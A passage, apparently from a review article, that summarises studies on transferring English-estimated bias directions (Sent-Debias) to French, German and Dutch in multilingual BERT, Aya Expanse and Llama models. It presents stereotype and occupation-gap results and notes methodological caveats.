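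Removing English directions might still weaken stereotypes. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (*Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, 2023) and Peng, Hu and colleagues (*Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, 2025) applied Sent-Debias with directions estimated in English. They measured how often a model gives the more stereotypical of two sentences the higher probability. The scores below are percentage-point distances from the ideal 50%, averaged over gender, race and religion.

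| Model | French | German | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 11.1 → 10.0 | 9.3 → 6.6 | 17.7 → 15.1 |
| Aya Expanse 8B, a generative model | 16.9 → 16.1 | 11.4 → 11.7 | 16.1 → 16.1 |
| Aya Expanse 8B, in a shared space | 16.9 → 9.4 | 11.4 → 6.9 | 16.1 → 7.8 |

Reusens and colleagues consider the results for multilingual BERT promising, but each test sample had only 40 sentence pairs, so one pair changes a sample's score by 2.5 points. For the last row, Peng and colleagues first trained an autoencoder on translated TED talks to map all the languages into a shared space of 128 dimensions, then removed the directions there. The improvement is much larger, but the main comparison doesn't test the autoencoder without debiasing, so the compression may explain part of the improvement.

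Results for decisions are weaker. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (Shao, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap in true positive rates between men and women when models predict occupations from biographies. With multilingual BERT, Sent-Debias fitted on English data reduced the gap from 27.6 to 25.2 points in German and from 22.8 to 22.3 in French. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap rose slightly in both languages. The English gap barely changed either, so poor transfer between languages is only part of the problem.

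Shao and colleagues propose estimating gender directions from several languages together and then from smaller groups of them, removing each direction in turn. This can find directions that a single estimate misses. They report that it works better than using one source language, even without data from the target language.

Transfer might work better in encoders trained with the English-teacher method, because they give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. But these experiments used general language models, so a developer would still need to run a gender probe in each language.
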